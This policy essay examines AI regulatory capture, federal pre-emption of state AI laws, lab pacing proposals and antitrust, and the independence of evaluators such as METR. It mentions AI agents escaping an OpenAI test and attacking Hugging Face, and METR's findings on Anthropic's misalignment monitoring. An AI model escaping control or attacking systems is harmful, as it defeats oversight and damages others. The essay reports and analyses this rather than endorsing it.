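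The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, argued that 50 different sets of state rules threatened innovation and America's lead in AI. In July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's original AI law. EPIC replied that the agency has no such authority.

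There is a reasonable case for a single standard. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. He also said that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of laws on how businesses use AI, but it is a poor argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

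CCIA's chief economist also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate uses CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Anyone who doubts those assumptions has little reason to rely on the estimate.

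AI developers have disagreed about federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for it, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state laws as too blunt. The executive order gave much of the industry what it wanted, but Trump issued it openly and it fits his general dislike of regulation. Capture remains possible, since companies lobbied for pre-emption and Sacks came from the industry. Capture would be easier to establish if the order had removed a useful law. A failed attempt harms the public only indirectly, for example if it frightens state legislators into weakening their own rules.

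The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 as a narrower successor to their June draft. It would stop states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. She hasn't released the full text. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to the bill's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

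*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is still short of the 60 votes most bills need, and Trump can veto what passes. With Democrats in control, a law that only overrides state AI rules has little chance in the new Congress. A law that adds to those rules will need Republican support, and its supporters may have to offer to override some state rules in return. Until Congress passes something, SB 53 stays in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

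## When leading AI companies ask for regulation, is that capture?

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's SB 53 publicly before it became law. This seems to have provoked David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws he thought were damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks was describing entry-barrier capture, in which a company wants the strict rule itself.

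### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a strict rule can win support from people with almost nothing in common. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The bootleggers didn't need to persuade the Baptists of anything, because both groups already wanted the same law, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it.

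R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The leading developers would then be the bootleggers, as in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so the same person could sincerely fear AI and also stand to gain or lose from the rules.

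Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This is the kind of coalition Yandle described, but we would also expect it if audits were a good idea. The details of a rule are better evidence of capture than the list of its supporters. For example, a bootlegger wants a law against selling alcohol, but a law that stopped people from drinking it would ruin his business too.

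### Why the same rule costs small companies more

Much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. A thorough safety audit may cost about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million.

Suppose audits cost every developer $20 million a year, and each developer would otherwise keep 10% of its revenue as profit. The table shows the effect on three invented companies, first if all of them have to pay for audits and then if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

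| Developer | Yearly revenue | Profit with no rule | Profit if everyone pays | Profit with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | $1 billion | $980 million | $980 million |
| Medium | $600 million | $60 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Small | $100 million | $10 million | −$10 million | $10 million |

If every developer pays for an audit, the large developer loses 2% of its profit and the small one can't stay in business. Suppose ten small developers close and half of their business moves to the large one. The large developer gains $500 million in revenue, which adds $50 million in profit. After paying $20 million for its own audit, it is $30 million better off than with no rule.

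The exemption lets the small developers survive, so the large one pays $20 million without gaining their customers. A selfish large company would therefore lobby against the rule if it included the exemption and for it if it didn't.

The exemption doesn't help the medium-sized developer, which loses a third of its profit. The exemption can also discourage growth. A company with $490 million in revenue makes $49 million in profit. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it has to pay for audits, and it won't make $49 million again until its revenue reaches $690 million.

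Lawmakers can soften this effect by giving larger companies more duties. The FRONTIER Act does this, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have yearly audits. Only the very largest, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

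The newsletter's remaining concern is a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations can do the work, a rich company can keep one on retainer while its smaller rivals wait for months. The bill would require government auditors to study the assessor market every year. Amuseonx also calls for published waiting times and for developers to be able to take their evidence to a new assessor without starting again.

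What the threshold measures also matters. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside testing for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A startup with no revenue but plenty of investors' money could cross that threshold, and might be the sort of rival a leading developer fears. But a startup that can afford such an expensive training run can probably afford the test.

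### Are AI safety rules especially easy to capture?

Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that leading AI companies' requests for regulation are a form of capture. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, Metcalf holds that powerful established companies can exploit safety rules for economic or political advantage, and that the captured rules would cause injustices of their own.

The claim deserves serious attention. Nobody can yet measure how much an audit lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas engineers can test whether a seat belt holds in a crash. A duty that only burdened rivals could therefore stay in force for years before anyone proved it useless. Regulators also depend on the leading developers for much of what they know about the danger, and few politicians want to vote against a measure presented as preventing a disaster.

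A captured rule would force founders to close companies whose models were no more dangerous than the market leader's. Customers would pay more, and researchers who rely on free models might lose them. The public would still face whatever risks the rule failed to reduce, and fewer companies would control the technology.

But this is a reason to write safety rules carefully. It doesn't show that any particular rule is captured. Having no rules can also be unjust, since the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to the risk.

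### The fight over "pacing"

The accusation came back much more loudly in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed what could go wrong. About 1,200 AI agents had escaped from an OpenAI test, and hundreds of them had attacked the platform.

Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what its rivals did. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of "unchecked AI progress", and he wanted governments to seek an understanding with countries such as China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him the same day.

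Sacks replied on X the next day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel" and disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

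Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. George Stigler's theory suggests industry leaders ask for regulation when they expect to profit from it.

#### Why not just slow down?

A company may have good reason not to slow down first, so Sacks's challenge isn't decisive. Suppose two developers each make $5 billion a year in profit while racing. If both slow down, each saves $2 billion on computing, keeps its customers and makes $7 billion. If only one slows down, it still saves the $2 billion but loses $4 billion in profit to its rival, so it makes $3 billion and the rival makes $9 billion. Each makes more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would make more if they both slowed down than if they both raced.

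So a developer can sincerely want a slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone. But a cartel would offer its members the same extra $2 billion each. The American Conservative argues that the developers are losing money on the race and want to spend less without being overtaken.

A size threshold doesn't refute this charge, because the members of a cartel profit by restraining each other. The magazine cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who promoted government-backed trade associations during the Great Depression to keep prices high. His plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees.

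Another problem for a cartel of leading AI developers is that outsiders would keep going. Mozilla estimated in September that models anyone can download were only about four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A cartel would therefore want to hold back outsiders, and Amodei does want tight controls on selling advanced chips to China. But someone who cared only about safety would also want outsiders to slow down, because a pause wouldn't prevent much harm if half the world ignored it.

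#### The antitrust problem

Sacks is right that each company can lawfully slow down by itself, but an agreement between companies to do so is legally riskier. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a pacing deal could look like an agreement to limit output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Felstead (2026) raised the same problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, well before Amodei's essay.

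Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had used public statements in favour of slowing down to make an illegal agreement. The case was then still at the allegation stage, so it is evidence that pacing carries a legal risk, but not that the companies broke the law.

Amodei wants the government to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", though it also sets out a way to hold safety talks. A waiver would be less worrying if it covered only named topics, such as how to contain AI agents, and officials attended the talks and published what the companies agreed to. A waiver that let companies discuss prices or customers would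 be hard to defend on safety grounds.

### Critics who want tougher rules

Other critics distrust the companies but want more regulation. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution makes a similar case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

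In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter about the article that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

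Karpf fears supervision too weak to restrain anyone, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's fear that rules would crush competitors. A rule could have both faults if it required expensive paperwork that large companies could afford and nobody checked. But Amodei had already asked for more than voluntary supervision in his June essay, which proposed that the government be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. If Congress gave the government that power, Karpf's objection about penalties would be much weaker.

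Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks commercial interests play a large part, and he warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that the calls to pace AI development came as cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies are worried about both safety and sales.

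In 2024 Amodei warned against legislating too prescriptively, and two years later he wanted the government to be able to block releases. By his account, the risks had become much clearer, especially after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at hacking. But over the same period Anthropic had become a market leader with more to protect, so the timing fits either concern about risk or commercial self-interest. Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. That is some evidence that he is sincere, although he could be sincere and still prefer rules that suit his company.

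### Does the charge hold up?

A selfish motive doesn't make a policy bad. A company that makes smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring one in every home, and the law could still save lives, so passing it wouldn't be capture.

The leading developers also haven't acted as if strict rules generally benefit them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which applied only to developers of very expensive models. The draft executive order that the White House shelved in May 2026 reportedly included 90-day government reviews before a model's release. *Free to Build*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against the order, though few companies could handle a 90-day wait more easily than theirs. If the report is right, it also strengthens the case that industry influence helped weaken the order, the reverse of what Sacks alleges.

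By September, Musk supported Amodei. He may have changed his mind after the Hugging Face attack, or he may prefer an agreement among developers to a government review.

Accusations of capture can serve private interests too. Someone who invests in AI companies may lose money if a safety law passes, and calling the law regulatory capture is a more acceptable public objection than admitting that. Yandle's account applies equally to opponents of regulation, with sincere believers in free markets as the Baptists and companies that want no rules as the bootleggers. Sacks is a technology investor, so anyone who discounts Amodei's argument because of his financial interest should discount Sacks's as well. It is better to examine the proposals themselves.

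In Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Erick Erickson warns that a federal approval process would keep startups out, but he names Meta as the competitor most at risk. By his figures, Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily pay for audits. It might lose the freedom to release open models, which is a different and better argument against the approval process.

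#### What would count as evidence

One sign of capture would be a threshold that exempts the company asking for the rule, as Mistral wanted for itself in Europe. On this test, the record favours the American developers. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both put their main duties on large companies, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended thresholds that protect startups when Sacks first made his accusation. OpenAI's lobbyists are backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act, although OpenAI would be in the group with the heaviest duties. OpenAI may be giving up less than it seems, because in return the bill would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

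Duties that only the leading companies can meet would be more suspicious. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market, and it treats open models as the target. A law could easily shut out open models if it required developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model.

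But open models pose a special problem. Anyone can remove the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests, so a strict test might fail an open model for good reason. An investigator could judge whether the test was meant to protect the public or the companies that sell closed models by checking whether the law held closed models to the same level of risk. The law might, for example, require testers to try to jailbreak a closed model as determinedly as they strip the safeguards from an open one. A test that assumed a closed model's safeguards always worked would favour the companies that sell closed models.

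*The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, suggests looking at who bears the burden of a proposal. Anthropic has to spend money and give up secrecy to let outsiders in, and the evaluators may publish bad news, so that commitment is fairly credible. The rest of Amodei's plan would also bind his competitors. That doesn't make the rest dishonest, since a slowdown needs several companies, but the rest deserves closer examination.

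Resistance to liability would also suggest capture. Erickson noticed that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. Audits cost a large company little compared with its revenue, while liability grows with the damage. A company seeking protection through regulation would want a law that shielded it from lawsuits if it passed an audit.

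Amodei rejected that bargain in November. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability or protect companies that comply with it from being sued. He also wants states to remain free to pass tougher safety rules in most areas. These positions are the opposite of what the capture theory predicts, at least for Anthropic.

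Amodei would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", but US product liability law sometimes makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it was careful. It is unclear whether Anthropic would accept that stricter standard. If Congress writes liability rules for AI, the amendments Anthropic requests on this point will be better evidence of its position than an essay.

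## Can an overseer be independent when the industry pays it or supplies its experts?

Outside auditors report more honestly when the companies they check can't choose them, set their fees or fire them. The best evidence is an experiment with pollution auditors in India. Most outside testers of AI models lack these protections. They also come from a small field, and many of the people who know how to test a frontier model used to work for a company that makes one.

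### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories that could pollute heavily in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file a yearly audit with the state's regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. No auditor could check the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that a factory could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), often less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them mostly as a formality.

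The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories, and changed four things for a randomly chosen half:

- A random draw decided which auditor the factory had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The other factories paid 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
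- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories still under the old system to check the auditors' numbers. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did.

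Most of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues considered whether regulatory capture might explain this, since captured officials could have set the limit at a level that factories could only just meet. In that case the engineers' readings should also have clustered just below the limit. They didn't, which showed that the auditors had made numbers up.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
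|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform greatly reduced false reporting but didn't end it. Some firms audited factories under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change. The researchers estimate that taking readings instead of inventing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit. The average fee rose by only 21,000, so higher pay doesn't fully explain the change either.

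The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings typically vary), and the dirtiest factories cut the most. They had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten. Honest audits would probably change less at a company that nobody can punish.

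Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe whichever auditor it gets, and a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor customers when factories choose who audits them. Donors to the study paid for the central fund, so the experiment didn't test a fund that the industry pays for.

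### Wall Street's self-regulator

The usual example of an industry-funded overseer is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers. It is a private organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A broker can't choose its examiner or negotiate its own fee, so FINRA avoids the worst feature of Gujarat's old system. But brokers as a group still pay for it. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, reports that regulatory fees from member firms supplied $958.8 million of FINRA's $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024, or about 59%.

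Defenders of the model can point out that fees let an overseer pay expert staff without asking Congress for money every year, which would help CAISI. FINRA can also end a firm's business by expelling it, because federal law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to be members. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules.

The best evidence against FINRA concerns investment bankers, whom its rules also cover. According to Tech Trenches, the legal scholar Andrew Tuch reviewed every disciplinary case FINRA brought between 2008 and 2013. He found that FINRA had sanctioned 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger or a registered sale of securities. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure.

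Eighteen is a very small number for six years that included a financial crisis, but nobody knows how many violations there were to find, and FINRA may have left the big deals to the SEC and private lawsuits. FINRA could also be much better at protecting small investors from their brokers than at policing the bankers who advise large companies.

### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He ran Google's AI work at the time, but stepped down in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

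Under his plan, industry would probably provide most of the money, which would have to be enough to attract good staff and pay for the computing power that tests require. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. The body would decide which benchmark scores make a model "Frontier-class" and regularly update that threshold. Developers would at first submit such models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States.

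The body would at first consult the developers when writing its tests. Later it would create its own "held-out" tests and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Tech Trenches objects that the companies would influence the funding, the tests and the threshold. The objection about the tests is the most convincing, because a developer that helped write a test knows what to train for. Hassabis has a reason for delaying secret tests, since developers know their models best and a new body would need their help. But Britain's AI Security Institute already finds vulnerabilities in leading models, so an outside body could probably prepare some secret tests from the start, as Tech Trenches recommends.

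The blog's worry about the threshold is less convincing. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency roughly triples every year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years (1 billion ÷ 3³). If nobody raised the threshold, the rules would start to apply to small companies, and Tech Trenches suspects the large ones would be happy to let this happen. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train. The body should raise the threshold when the public has better defences or when tests show that models at the old level are harmless, not merely because more companies can reach it.

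Amodei wanted a tougher body, a federal agency that could from its first day block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House was more interested in the FINRA model. Eastland and Cook, in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX had praised Hassabis's recommendations. Praise from companies the body would inspect may mean that they expect it to be lenient, or only that they prefer it to that summer's unpredictable interventions.

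The Information reported that the draft order then stalled (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports that the three companies now plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has announced what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

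This version has neither compulsory membership nor a government agency above it, the features that give FINRA its power. The companies first wanted federal oversight and the administration couldn't agree on it, so this version isn't good evidence of a plot to escape regulation. It could still lead to capture that weakens regulation if the companies later cite their own body as a reason for Congress not to create a stronger one.

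### METR moves in

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work at the company, with the employee-like access Amodei had offered in September. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

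The publication terms are good. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of a model's architecture. METR may tell readers about any removal and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators on a middle tier get less information than METR but may also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission.

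METR had much weaker terms only months earlier. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a company could withdraw unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Readers of such a report can't know whether a company with something to hide has dropped out. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval.

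METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). It raised $71 million in six months, and its funders include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. But it depends on developers for access to their models and for large amounts of free use. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. METR began as a team within a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who is now CAISI's head of AI safety.

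Critics have also pointed out that some of METR's funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into studying AI risk. These funders could make METR too pessimistic about AI, but they have little reason to want it to go easy on Anthropic. Friendships with the company's staff are a more plausible source of leniency. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

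Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last problem is the most serious, because neither more staff nor stricter rules about friendships would fix it.

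| | Gujarat's reform | Hassabis's proposal, at first | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseer? | A random draw decides | One body reviews every developer | Anthropic |
| Who pays it? | A central fund | Mostly industry | Foundations and other donors |
| Who repeats its tests? | Independent engineers | Not specified | Nobody is required to |
| What happens if the company refuses? | The regulator can close the factory | Nothing, since review is voluntary | Bad publicity |

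### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than its list of funders. In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report, in which the company claimed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

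METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A captured reviewer would have had good reason to omit that last finding, because no outsider could have noticed. Two days after this review, METR also published a critical study of OpenAI's internal monitoring. So METR doesn't seem to be protecting either company, at least when criticism only mildly embarrasses them.

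But the main conclusion suited Anthropic, and METR's criticism isn't known to have delayed any release. We would learn more if METR found a serious danger shortly before a profitable launch. If Anthropic then postponed the launch, or METR published a warning and kept its access, Gyges's answer would start to look too pessimistic.

Good terms can also matter less than whether employees are willing to talk, because evaluators who have to rely on official documents alone can easily miss a problem that is widely known inside the company. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a draft of its own staff's criticisms of that report. METR also interviewed key employees.

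### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said the three broke its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, and called this a breach of trust. It told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

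The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators.

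The two accounts are partly compatible, since an employee can break a reasonable rule on confidential information while talking to an evaluator for a good reason. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need the messages, the policy in force when the researchers sent them, and some idea of how OpenAI treats similar breaches unrelated to safety, none of which is public.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the firings may have made other employees more cautious. Boeing employees who represented the FAA had similar worries about their careers, and one of them didn't report a concern about MCAS. Evaluators can reduce this caution if their contracts state which information employees may share with them and protect those who share it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, but it could withdraw that encouragement more easily than a contractual right.

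Afterwards, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. The agreements suggest that OpenAI didn't want to be rid of METR, though it may still have wanted tighter control over what METR hears.

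### Comparing the remedies

Reformers have proposed several ways to make overseers less dependent on industry, but only the changes tried in Gujarat have been tested in a randomised experiment.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, pooled pay and repeat tests | The Gujarat experiment | Repeat tests use scarce experts twice |
| A federal clearinghouse for auditors | Gujarat, indirectly | Political control of the clearinghouse |
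| Waiting periods before industry jobs | Studies of US officials | Fewer experts accept public jobs |
| A duty to publish findings | Individual cases | Details can help attackers or rivals |
| Public advocates with access to the regulator's files | A theoretical argument | Slower decisions and more people who know secrets |

**Assigned auditors.** The six companies that met the White House's task force on 3 December each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Each can pick its own, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). This closely resembles Gujarat's old system, except that the factories had a deadline for the report. The companies could improve their arrangement cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors.

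Repeat tests are harder to apply to AI than to pollution, because two honest teams that attack the same model may find different flaws, while two honest engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar results. Suppose an honest team has a 60% chance of finding any given flaw and a careless team has a 20% chance. If a second team, known to be honest, then tests the same model independently, the chance that it finds a given flaw the first team missed is 24% if the first team was honest (0.4 × 0.6) and 48% if it was careless (0.8 × 0.6). With ten flaws, the second team would find an average of 2.4 missed flaws in the first case and 4.8 in the second, a difference that could easily be luck. With a hundred flaws across many models, the difference would be hard to miss. Repeat tests could therefore reveal a careless evaluator over several years, but officials shouldn't punish an evaluator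 for a single missed flaw.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to Gujarat's reform. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and pay them through an industry fee. The fee would be opt-in, which is a weakness if a developer that expects a bad audit can stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed none in a given year, though some disputed that they had to.

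According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have also made federal agencies less independent of the president. This is a problem for the proposed federal clearinghouse, because political appointees could assign a lenient auditor to a company they favor. Assigning auditors by a public random draw would make this harder.

The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers suggest that job prospects affect officials' decisions, which is a reason to make government testers wait a year or so before joining a developer. But a year is a long time in AI, and the wait may deter people from becoming government testers at all. A rule against hiring people from developers would do more damage, because it would have excluded METR's founder and some of the British institute's leaders.

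The field can't easily spare people with industry ties. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes has said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Suppose an experienced team finds 8 of a model's 10 serious flaws but plays down one out of loyalty to old colleagues. A team with no ties to the industry finds 5 and reports them all. The public learns of 7 flaws from the first team and 5 from the second, so strict independence would make it less safe. If the experienced team played down four flaws, the public would learn of only 4 and would be better off with the outsiders. A milder rule could keep most of the expertise by barring people only from testing a former employer or a company where a partner or close friend works.

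METR's review shows the value of letting an evaluator publish without permission, since readers learned that the evidence Anthropic had withheld made its monitoring look weaker. A legal duty to publish would be stronger because the company couldn't negotiate it away. But details of a flaw can help attackers, and a developer may share fewer secrets with an evaluator that has to write about them. METR's terms deal with both problems fairly well by allowing narrow redactions that METR can tell readers about. A law could copy those terms and also delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw.

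In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public interest group a role in regulation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to take the company to court if the regulator wouldn't. A company that had won over the regulator would then have to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a company might manage this, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for the role.

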